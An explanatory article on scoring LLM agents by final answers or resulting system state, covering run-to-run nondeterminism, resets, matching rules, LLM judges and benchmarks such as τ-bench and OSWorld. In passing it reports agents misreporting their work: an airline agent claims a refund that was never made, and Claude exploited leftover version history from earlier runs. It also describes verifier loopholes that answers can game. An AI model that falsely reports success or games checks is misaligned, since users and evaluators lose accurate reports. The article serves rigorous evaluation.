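# Scoring LLM agents by their answers or by the state they leave behind, over repeated runs

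## What is scored, and why the same agent gets different results

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) plus the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. That software, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, the tools, the loop that feeds each tool's result back to the model, and any memory. Agents repair code, change bookings, process refunds and operate desktop programs. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks. Each task has an instruction, a starting state for the system the agent will act on, and a rule for deciding success. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and the verifier is the program that marks the run pass or fail.

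An output-based check compares only the agent's final answer with an expected string, pattern or schema. A state-based check inspects the database, files or application after the run. The two checks can give different verdicts on the same run. The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single verdict is hard to interpret with either check.

### One run from start to finish

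Take an invented web shop. Its database lists two open orders for a customer, Dana: order 1182, a kettle for 60 dollars, and order 1183, a set of mugs for 24 dollars. The refunds table is empty. Under the shop's policy a customer may cancel any order that has not shipped, and the shop keeps a handling fee of 5 dollars. Dana's opening message asks the agent to cancel "my order" and say how much money will come back. A second language model, the simulated user, plays Dana. A successful run might go like this:

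1. The agent calls a search tool with Dana's email address and gets both orders back.
2. It asks which order Dana means, and the simulated user replies that it is the kettle.
3. It looks up the cancellation policy.
4. It calls the cancellation tool on order 1182, which changes the order's status to "cancelled".
5. It calls the refund tool, which adds a row for 55 dollars to the refunds table.
6. It writes its final answer: order 1182 is cancelled and 55 dollars will come back.

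The final state differs from the starting state by one changed row and one new row. Any other change, such as a cancelled set of mugs, would be a side effect.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, give these parts a formal notation. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, contains 507 business tasks, many of them close to the kettle order, and each task is a tuple

$$x = (b_0, g, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C})$$

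where b₀ is the starting state of the database, g the user's goal, 𝒯 the set of tools, 𝒰 the rules for the simulated user and 𝒞 a list of hidden checks. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is the product of them all. Suppose the shop's verifier has four checks: order 1182 is cancelled, the refunds table holds one row for 55 dollars, nothing else has changed, and the final answer gives the refund as 55 dollars. A run that meets the first three and misses the fourth scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, a fail.

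Engineers use other words for the same parts. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a run is a "trial", a verifier is a "grader" and the final state is the "outcome". In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The answer and the state can each be right or wrong, so the kettle task can end in four ways.

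| | State right | State wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer right | The agent cancels the kettle, refunds 55 dollars and reports 55. Both checks pass. | The agent works out the refund and reports 55 dollars, but never calls the cancellation tool. Only the output-based check passes. |
| Answer wrong | The agent cancels the kettle and refunds 55 dollars, but tells Dana to expect 60. Only the state-based check passes. | The agent cancels the mugs, refunds 19 dollars and reports 19. Both checks fail. |

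In the top right cell, the agent tells Dana the correct refund amount, but the kettle ships and the refund never arrives. An agent that cancels both orders but mentions only the kettle belongs in the same cell, because its answer is correct but doesn't show the extra cancellation. In the bottom left cell, the shop's records are correct but Dana is misinformed.

### Sampling

Now restore the database and start the same agent on the same task. It may well land in a different cell, and the first reason is the way a language model produces text. The model works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

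$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here yᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, approaching 100% as T approaches 0. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

Sampling an unlikely token may change only a phrase in a chat, but in an agent run it can determine whether the agent asks Dana which order to cancel or picks one itself, and every later step builds on that choice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies for solving the task, which moved benchmark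 scores by several points between repeats.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding and in theory gives the same output every time. Users of some leading models can no longer do this. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires requests to leave out the temperature whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. *Day 0 Support*, documentation from the third-party model gateway LiteLLM, lists temperature as unsupported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

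### Variation at temperature 0

Even where the setting exists, it does not produce identical outputs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave an early systematic demonstration in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They tested five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with subjects from European history to college mathematics. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the random seed and ran each model ten times on each set. On some sets, the best and worst of the ten runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15%. No model gave repeatable accuracy on all eight sets.

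The responses varied more in wording than in the chosen option. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on half of the college mathematics questions, but its ten responses were not identical as text on any of them. Longer responses tended to be less stable. The team also reports a gap of up to 70% between "best possible" accuracy, which counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and "worst possible" accuracy, which counts it only if all ten did. Both figures combine results from all ten runs, so neither is the score of an actual run.

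These were single answers to exam questions by models that are now old, so the percentages do not carry over to agents. The more durable finding came from a side experiment, in which the team ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs (the processors that run most language models) without the usual speed optimisations and got deterministic output. This suggested that the servers caused the variation. The team published the study in 2025 as *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*.

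The root cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for each token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two greedy runs on the same question diverging as a result. At the token where they diverged, the leading candidates in one run were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the other they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a lead of 0.01 percentage points was enough for the second run to choose "have", and the rest of its answer was generated from that word.

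Researchers disagree about what changes the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary LLM serving, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated a thousand times, gives the same bits every time. It attributes the change to batch size instead. A server processes requests from many users together, and the GPU routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. The batch explanation looks stronger, and it fits the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who varied batch size, GPU type and the number of GPUs. Across twelve such configurations, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage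 points with 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers.

Thinking Machines Lab also tested the fix its explanation implies. It first sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used routines that keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all thousand completions matched.

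This fix slows the server. In a smaller test by the same lab, a workload that took 26 seconds on the standard server took 42 to 55 seconds in deterministic form. In one case reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. The deterministic modes of the two popular open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, also fail in some settings. In *Vosti* (2026), Qin, Du and colleagues compared logits bit by bit while varying batch size, the splitting of prompts and the reuse of cached results. vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison with a Llama model, but both servers' modes produced mismatches under every kind of variation with a Gemma model. A mismatch in the last bits may not change a token, but it could when two tokens are nearly tied, and a long agent run has many chances for that. Qin and colleagues built their own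 server, which passed all their comparisons but is slower than the ordinary modes.

### The environment and the simulated user

Even if the model always produced identical text for identical input, two runs could still differ because the system the agent acts on can respond differently. The shop's cancellation tool may respond immediately in one run but time out in the next, so that the agent has to decide whether to retry.

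Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* has the best measurements of how computing resources affect an agent's results. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and scaffold under six resource settings. Under the strictest limit, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors, largely because the system shut down any workspace that exceeded its allowance even briefly. With no limit, only 0.5% of attempts ended in such errors, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

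Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Up to three times the standard allowance, errors fell but the success rate changed by no more than noise, since most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, extra memory let the agent use approaches it could not use before, such as installing large software packages. The 6-point gain comes from comparing set-ups with different limits, so an evaluator who fixes the limits will not see it between repeats. Memory spikes and slow connections do vary between runs of the same set-up. Anthropic staff also noticed that pass rates shifted with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but they have not measured the effect.

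In a conversational task, the simulated user also varies between runs, because it is a language model subject to the same sampling and rounding. When the agent asks which order to cancel, the user may reply "the kettle" in one run and "the one I placed on Tuesday" in another. If Dana placed both orders on Tuesday, the agent has a harder problem in the second run. Li and colleagues limit this variation by fixing the opening request and having the simulated customer cooperate, keep the same objective, and disclose further facts only when the agent asks. The wording of the replies still varies, but only the agent can call tools that change the database, so an odd reply can do damage only through what the agent does with it.

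### Fresh runs

Repeated runs of a task are informative only if each one starts from the same restored state and shares no data or memory with earlier runs. Without a reset, the agent's second run in the shop would start with order 1182 already cancelled and the refund already on record. The agent could pass a state-based check by doing nothing, or pass an output-based check by reading the 55 dollars from the refunds table. If it issued the refund again, it would fail because the first run had already issued it.

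For these reasons, Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt and open a separate tool session for it. Two attempts at the same task must not share database rows, cached tool results or side effects. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Shared state can also lower scores, because leftover files or exhausted memory may cause several runs to fail, and a single fault in the environment is then counted several times.

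Resetting the environment cannot undo everything an agent does. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that returns an agent and its working directory to an earlier point. It can restore deleted files and reverse edits, but it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. An agent that sends real emails or charges real cards therefore cannot be returned to a clean starting state, so a benchmark has to give it replicas of the email and payment services.

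The agent's memory must also be cleared between runs. Zhuang and colleagues tested a strategy that resets the environment after each failure and gives the agent notes on its previous attempts. The agent completed more tasks this way than when it continued from where it was. But because the second attempt depends on the first, the results do not estimate how often the agent succeeds without notes from earlier attempts.

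### The success rate

The simplest summary of the fresh runs is the share that pass. Suppose the shop's benchmark has four tasks and the evaluator runs each five times.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Share passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the kettle | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 80% |
| Change an address | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
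| Refund one item of three | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | 40% |
| Refuse a late return | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| All tasks | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 55% |

For N tasks with m runs each, of which cᵢ pass on task i, the success rate is

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m}$$

which here is (0.8 + 1 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 55%. Averaging the five columns gives the same figure. Research papers usually label this quantity pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers use the label for a score from just one run per task. An evaluator who had stopped after one column of this table could have published 25% or 75%.

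The average hides differences between the tasks. The agent handles the address change reliably but succeeds at the partial refund only roughly half the time. Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k, show this difference. The agent failed the late return in all five runs. According to Anthropic, when a capable model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is usually broken, either because the instruction omits something the verifier requires or because the verifier rejects valid solutions. Five failures are too few to establish that the late return task is broken, but they justify reading the records of those runs before blaming the agent.

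## The case for checking the agent's answer

For some tasks, the agent's final answer is the only thing to check. Suppose Dana asks how much money she would get back if she cancelled the kettle, but doesn't want to cancel it yet. The correct final state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. The evaluator has to read the answer to find out whether the agent worked out the $55 refund.

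An output-based check also needs no access to the system behind the answer. The evaluator doesn't have to build a copy of the shop or write a database query, and can test agents on other people's websites. Comparing two strings takes almost no time or computation. Evaluators can sometimes skip the reset between runs as well. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting platform and other sites, and notes that many of the tasks only read data and leave nothing to restore. Skipping the reset is safe only if the agent really changes nothing, which an output-based check cannot confirm.

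The same check carries over to other environments. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, most of them modelled on a different era of web design. The average shop page has about 4 links, buttons and other controls in one version and 35 in another. Each of the 231 goals still has the same reference answer in all six versions, whereas a check that looked for a particular page element might need rewriting for each design. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) shows that *WebArena*'s checks also work for agents that call a site's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. State-based checks can score these agents too, because they do not prescribe the agent's steps either.

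### Exact match

The strictest method accepts an answer only if it equals the reference. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in a benchmark of 466 questions for general assistants. One of the easier questions asks for the enrolment count of a clinical trial on acne patients, listed on a US government health website (answer: 90). A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find his astronaut group, and report which member of that group spent the least time in space and for how many minutes (answer: White; 5876).

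Mialon and colleagues compare this design to proof of work, in which a computer must solve a puzzle whose solution is hard to find but easy to verify. An agent is very unlikely to arrive at "White; 5876" by luck, so that answer is good evidence that the agent did the research, even though the verifier checks none of the steps. An evaluator needs only a way to send the agent questions. The expensive part is running the agent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one agent answered the 165 public questions for 73 dollars and another for 1,686 dollars.

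GAIA's design works only if each question has exactly one short answer, so two further annotators independently answered every question. The team kept the 68% of questions that were good as first written and corrected or removed the rest. Each question took about two hours of annotators' time, which offsets part of the time saved on marking. The team also left out tasks in which the agent would post a comment, upload a file or book a meeting, because such tests could spam real websites.

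GAIA prompts the agent to end with a number, as few words as possible, or a list separated by commas. The verifier then normalises the answer, removing differences in form that should not count. The scoring code from Hugging Face, which hosts the benchmark, deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas and converts what is left to a number, which must equal the reference exactly. The answer "89,706.00" rightly passes when the reference is 89706.00, but "90 participants" fails when the reference is 90, because the code cannot convert the phrase to a number.

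Whether that second verdict is an error depends on the instructions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for benchmark designers, treats breaking a stated format as a genuine failure. This is reasonable when another program will read the answer, but a person who asked about the trial would have been satisfied. Normalisation can also remove too much. A rule that deletes all punctuation turns both "C++" and "C#" into "c", so the verifier accepts the wrong programming language.

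Mialon and colleagues describe GAIA as robust to the randomness of token generation because only the final answer counts. Differences in wording therefore don't affect the score, but an agent can still be right on one run and wrong on the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats correctness on the same GAIA question as random from run to run, because agents retrieve live web results and chain many steps together. Princeton's *Benchmark* page recommends GAIA for measuring consistency because a unique answer makes this variation easier to study. With a fixed reference and a deterministic verifier, a change of verdict must come from the agent or the web, not the marking.

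Agents now answer nearly all of GAIA's questions correctly. In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, while human annotators scored 92%. The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, from June 2026, scored 93.36%.

### Required phrases

Many correct answers are full sentences, which exact match would reject. *WebArena* uses exact match for some questions, such as which customer has the most cancellations ("Samantha Jones"). For others, it introduces a looser rule, must_include, which accepts any answer containing the reference text. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The verifier checks for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" and ignores the words around them. It correctly rejects an answer that gives only the name. Human testers also made the mistake of leaving out the email address.

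Ignoring the other words also causes errors. "The customer is not Sean Miller, and sean@gmail.com is someone else's address" contains both phrases and passes. So does an answer that lists every customer in the database with their email addresses. If the shop has 10 kettles in stock and the agent reports 100, a plain text search finds "10" inside "100" and accepts the answer. Zhu and colleagues ask designers to guard against negation, agents that list every possible answer, and reference answers simple enough to guess.

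TimeWarp's verifiers avoid some of these errors. They match whole words, so "10" does not match "100". A rule called must_exclude fails any answer that contains a given phrase. If the question is which product Dana is cancelling, a verifier could require "kettle" and exclude "mugs", so that an answer naming both fails. It would also wrongly reject "the kettle, not the mugs", a fault that Ishmam and Marino searched their verifiers for. For yes/no questions, a verifier can be limited to the first sentence, so that a "yes" later in the explanation does not cause a correct "no" to fail.

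### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. One trap goal in TimeWarp asks for the name of an article about the Indian prime minister testing positive for COVID-19, but the news site has no such article. A designer could check the answer with the pattern `no (such )?article`, in which the question mark makes "such" optional. It matches both "No such article exists" and "There is no article on this". It misses "I searched the site and found nothing", which is just as correct. The designer can add alternatives, but only for wordings they think of.

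Patterns work better for answers with a fixed format, such as dates and order numbers. TimeWarp's verifiers can anchor a pattern to the start or end of the answer, which prevents a match in the middle of a longer string. A pattern can still accept a wrong answer that has the right format. For example, `[0-9]{4}` matches any four digits, so it accepts order 1183 when the correct order is 1182.

### Numbers and lists

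A numeric match reads the answer as a number x and accepts it if it lies close enough to the reference a:

$$|x - a| \le \delta$$

Here δ is the tolerance. TimeWarp's version parses "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen" as numbers, and sets δ to zero unless the task specifies otherwise. One goal is to find the difference in population between the largest cities of Canada and Australia, and the reference answer is about 2.5 million. With a tolerance of 0.1 million, the check correctly passes 2,533,124 and fails 2 million.

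The same leniency would be a mistake for Dana's refund. A 10% tolerance on 55 dollars allows an error of 5.50 dollars, so an agent that forgets the handling fee and answers 60 dollars passes. The tolerance has to be smaller than the error from the most likely mistake, and for money it should usually be zero.

A list match splits the answer into items and compares them with the reference items, with or without regard to order. When a TimeWarp goal is to list the three biogeochemical cycles in the biology article, "water, nitrogen, carbon" should pass in any order. When the goal is to follow the first link from page to page and list the titles visited, the order matters. A list match can also keep an agent from passing by listing everything, because extra items count against it. The tests that Hazy Research, a Stanford group, published for its GAIA-style scorer require the match to fail when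 the lists differ in length.

Splitting an answer into list items can go wrong, as it does with GAIA's astronaut question. The question's instructions require commas as thousands separators, but GAIA's code splits lists at commas as well as semicolons. If an agent follows the instructions and answers "White; 5,876", the code splits the answer into three items, "White", "5" and "876". The reference answer, "White; 5876", has two items, so a scorer that compares lengths rejects a correct answer.

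### Structured output

Designers can avoid many of these problems by asking for structured output, usually in JSON, a text format in which each value has a named field. A schema specifies which fields the answer must have and what type of value each one holds. For the kettle order, the agent might return `{"status": "SUCCESS", "order": 1182, "refund": 55}`. If the schema requires the refund to be a number, the check accepts this answer and rejects one that gives the refund as "soon". It also accepts a refund of 60, because the schema restricts only the type of the value, not the amount.

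A schema check thus confirms that an answer has the right form, so another program can read the fields without guessing where the number is. It does not check the answer against what happened in the shop. Tighter schemas, with a list of permitted status codes or a maximum refund, reject more invalid answers. But to tell 55 from 60, the verifier has to compare the field with a reference value, and even a match does not show that the agent issued the refund.

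*WebArena Verified*, a revision of WebArena's 812 tasks, replaces the search for required phrases with comparisons suited to each type of data. It asks for an answer that follows a schema and includes an explicit status code. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the task itself states the expected format, so the agent does not have to guess it. Evaluators can also score recorded runs later, without keeping the websites running, as ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains. *Web$hell* (2026) used this verifier on the 789 tasks it could reproduce.

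The revision also allows tasks that only retrieve information to be scored on the agent's answer alone. In ServiceNow's *Evaluation* guide, every task has one check of the agent's response, covering the operation it reports, the status and any data it retrieved. For tasks that change something, the verifier typically also inspects the requests the browser sent to the site, so a reported status of "success" alone does not count as proof.

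### Language models as judges

String rules can misgrade answers whose meaning depends on how their parts relate. One *WebArena* task asks the agent to compare the walking and driving times between two places, and the reference answer is 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car. A search for the two times would accept an answer that swaps them. Zhou and colleagues gave such answers to GPT-4 and prompted it to help a teacher grade a student. The model labels each answer correct, partially correct or incorrect, and only correct answers pass. It can accept "2:58 walking, 21 min driving" without a rule for every way of writing a time.

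In a manual check, the GPT-4 judge's verdicts matched the researchers' on 39 of 40 examples. But 49 of the 82 examples that needed a judge had a date or duration as the answer, so for those GPT-4 only had to recognise different ways of writing the same value. Ordinary code can do most of that, and *WebArena Verified* dropped the judge.

Judges also make mistakes. Ishmam and Marino tested their judge, GPT-5.1, on a task with three confirmation codes. It rejected the right codes because they came in a different order, although the task had not specified an order. Zhu and colleagues found that *WebArena*'s judge accepted an empty reply on impossible tasks, where the reference is "N/A".

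Mialon and colleagues objected more generally that a judge normally has to be stronger than the model it marks, which leaves nothing suitable to mark the strongest models. This matters less when the judge has a reference answer, since comparing two answers is easier than finding one. Research teams also use different judges. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses GPT-4o, while *Surfer 2* (2025) takes a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, so their scores are not strictly comparable. A vote can average out random variation between the judges, but not an error that all five share.

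Strict matching can also fail an agent for formatting alone, and the reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) overturn such failures. TimeWarp addresses this by writing the string rules more carefully and using a judge only for the 2 of 231 goals that the rules cannot cover. Language model agents drafted the rules, along with three correct answers and three near misses for each goal. Other agents then tried to construct answers that would get the wrong verdict, and the researchers reviewed the cases these agents flagged. Each verifier had to accept the correct answers and reject both the near misses and the reference answers to other tasks.

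The finished verifiers agreed with the GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the runs that Ishmam and Marino collected for training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge had passed 757 of the 768 runs, and a verifier that accepted every run would have agreed with it 98.6% of the time. The near misses are a better test because they resemble the wrong answers that a carelessly written rule would accept.

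### Codes that show an action took place

A designer can make an agent's answer better evidence of what it did by having the system reveal a code only after the agent completes the action. In TimeWarp's shop, the order confirmation page displays a code such as 59EC38CAE8, which the agent must include in its answer. The shop computes the code from the product and the chosen option with a hash function, which turns any input into a string that looks random. The codes appear to be ten-digit hexadecimal numbers, so there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities and an agent has almost no chance of guessing the right one. The evaluator can compute the correct code in advance and compare it with the agent's answer, without checking the shop's records.

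Because this code depends only on the product and the option, it is the same in every run. An agent that kept notes from an earlier run, or had seen the answers in its training data, could repeat the code without placing an order. A number that changes with every request prevents this. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) uses one in a test where the user asks an agent to carry out a project plan, such as buying equipment, one step at a time. Each step has a completion code in the plan, and each request carries a new work-order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a receipt such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941", and the verifier requires an exact match. The completion code shows that the agent chose the right step, and the work-order number shows that it did not copy an old receipt.

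But both parts are in the agent's prompt before it acts, so the receipt does not prove that anything happened outside the conversation. In the main experiment, writing the line is the action. The researchers replayed 227 turns in which the user brought up a finished step again, and Qwen3.6-35B wrote a new receipt in 103 of them. In 58 of those replies, it had first stated that the step was already done. When the same model had to call a real tool instead, it repeated finished steps in only about 2% of such turns. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a second score, which uses regular expressions to discount codes that the agent mentions while refusing.

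The two designs can be combined. Dana's shop could issue a code only after the refund goes through, and compute it from the order, the amount and a secret number that the evaluator changes before every run. A correct code in the answer would show that the agent refunded 55 dollars for the kettle in that run, but not that it left the mugs alone, because the code depends only on the refund.

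## The case for checking the state the agent leaves behind

The shop's database shows whether the agent left Dana's mugs alone, which a refund code cannot show. When the task is to change something, the changed record is the result, and the agent's answer is only a report about it that can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded 686 dollars, while the database has no record of either.

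A state-based check also leaves the agent free to choose its route. The shop's agent can read the cancellation policy before or after it finds the orders, retry a failed call, or ask Dana one question or three. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), a shopping agent receives a request and later a follow-up that changes it. The agent can wait for the follow-up before selecting anything, or fill the cart at once and correct it afterwards. Both routes earn the same score if the final cart holds only the right tortillas and spread, in the right quantities. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *OSWorld* that benchmarks comparing an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration assume one solution per task and penalise correct alternatives.

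### Comparing the whole database with a goal

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, 7 of which can change the database. The shop has 115 tasks and the airline has 50.

In one shop task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose. Her instructions are to take whichever option saves more money, but to find out the saving for both. Returning the bottle saves its price, 54.04 dollars, and the exchange saves 41.64 dollars, so the correct outcome is the return. The scoring works as follows:

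1. The task's author has recorded the one permitted write, a call to the return tool with order #W2890441, the bottle's item number and Mei's credit card.
2. The tools are deterministic, so applying this call to the starting database always produces the same goal database.
3. After the conversation, the verifier compares the final database with the goal database and sets r_action to 1 if they are identical and to 0 otherwise.
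4. It searches the agent's messages to Mei for "54.04" and "41.64" and sets r_output to 1 if both appear and to 0 otherwise.
5. It multiplies the two results to get the reward r:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

An agent that files the return and quotes both amounts scores 1 × 1 = 1. If it files the return but quotes only 54.04, it scores 1 × 0 = 0, because Mei asked about both options. If it quotes both amounts and then makes the exchange, it scores 0 × 1 = 0. Looking up other orders does not affect the score, because reading does not change the database.

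τ-bench therefore combines a state-based check with a search for required phrases. The phrase search has the weaknesses described in the previous section, but it covers information that Mei needs and the database does not record. Yao and colleagues also note that a reward of 1 may not be sufficient for success, since an agent might file the return without asking Mei to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the same final database.

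A verifier can compare two databases quickly with a hash function. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the software writes the expected and final databases in a standard format, computes a hash of each and passes the run if the hashes match. A difference in any field changes the hash and fails the run. The software then lists the differences so that an engineer can see whether the agent cancelled the wrong order or only mistyped a street name.

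### Why each task must have one correct end state

This comparison is fair only if the goal database is the only correct one. Suppose Mei's instructions did not say how she wants her refund. The simulated user might choose her credit card in one run and another payment method in the next. Both returns would be correct, but only one would match the goal database. The task writer therefore has to specify the user's identity, wishes and preferences so fully that the policy allows only one outcome.

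Yao and colleagues did this by trial and error. They drafted an instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on it, read the record of the run, removed any ambiguity they found and repeated the process. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected all those with a low or zero success rate. They describe this as trading slow, careful annotation for fast evaluation. Each task is annotated once, and marking each later run takes almost no time.

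Language models can now do much of the work of writing tasks and their verifiers. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build 40 tasks for personal assistants that work with real calendars, email, notes and files. The model wrote the instruction, the starting state, the expected result and the verifier. A second agent checked each task and sent faulty ones back, for an average of 2.67 rounds of repair. Three human annotators reviewed the tasks at the end. An accepted task cost 35 to 40 dollars and took one to two hours.

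The requirement also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Li and colleagues left out workflows with several defensible resolutions when they built Thinkingbox-Bench. A company could reasonably answer a complaint about a late parcel with a voucher, a partial refund or an apology, but a task with a single goal database needs a policy that prescribes one of them. Scores on such benchmarks are therefore better evidence of how well agents work where written rules determine the outcome than of how well they handle cases that call for judgement.

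Designers have found ways to loosen the requirement. *EgoUseBench* allows several acceptable goal states for one task. Its verifier normalises the final state and each goal, and passes the run if any goal matches. The normalisation keeps the selected items, their quantities and any required fields. It ignores the order in which the cart displays them and converts equivalent packages to the requested unit, so two packs of six can match a request for twelve. In *EVA-Bench*, the caller can sometimes prove their identity in more than one way, so the verifier checks the login separately and leaves it out of the hash. Timestamps need similar treatment, because two correct runs can write the same record at different times.

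### Testing the differences between start and end

AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, takes a different approach. Its verifiers run a set of small tests on what changed between the starting and final databases. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, works through a task in which the agent has to send payment requests through the Venmo app to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Besides checking the agent's answer, the tests cover three points:

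- which tables in the database changed
- whether any payment request that existed before the run was edited or deleted
- whether the new requests match the expected shares, with the coworker's name used to pair them up

The task author does not have to describe the entire final database. Correct runs can differ in details that the tests do not mention, so this design works better for tasks with several valid end states. But the author has to anticipate the changes that should fail a run. The dinner tests, for example, never count the new requests. If the agent sends one of them twice, both copies match the same coworker and the run passes. Abrich fixed this by adding a test that requires exactly one new request per coworker, and AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends such counts.

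### Inspecting files and applications

A desktop computer has no single database to compare. Its state is spread over documents, settings, browser data and open windows, and much of it changes without the agent's involvement. Xie and colleagues therefore gave each of OSWorld's 369 tasks its own evaluation script, built from 134 different evaluation functions. A task runs in five stages:

1. The software starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a stored snapshot, then downloads files and opens programs so that the agent finds work in progress.
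2. The agent works with the mouse and keyboard.
3. The software prepares the machine for marking, for example by saving an open document or restarting an application.
4. The script collects the evidence, such as a spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the accessibility tree, which is a structured description of what is on the screen.
5. An evaluation function tests this evidence and returns a score of 1 for success, 0 for failure or, on some tasks, a fraction for partial success.

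One script checks whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, and another checks whether a table it produced is accurate. If the correct answer changes over time, such as a paper's citation count, the script looks up the current value when it scores the run. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent should then leave the computer unchanged. An agent that gave up or crashed would also leave it unchanged, so the agent gets credit only if it declares the task infeasible.

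These scripts take specialised work to write. Nine of the authors, all with computer science backgrounds, wrote the starting set-ups and the scripts. To read the state of some programs, they had to open debugging ports in the Chrome browser and the VLC media player, write extensions for a code editor and decrypt account data in the Thunderbird email program.

A script also checks only the state it reads. A script that only checked whether Amazon's cookies were gone would pass an agent that had deleted every cookie in the browser. Liang and colleagues take snapshots of a computer's state in their benchmark, but their example commands for reminders and notes return only the titles. Comparing those snapshots alone would miss a reminder with the right title but the wrong date.

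### Running tests on the finished software

When the task is to write or repair software, the evaluator can run the software. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. The test doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the code, so two very different repairs can pass the same tests.

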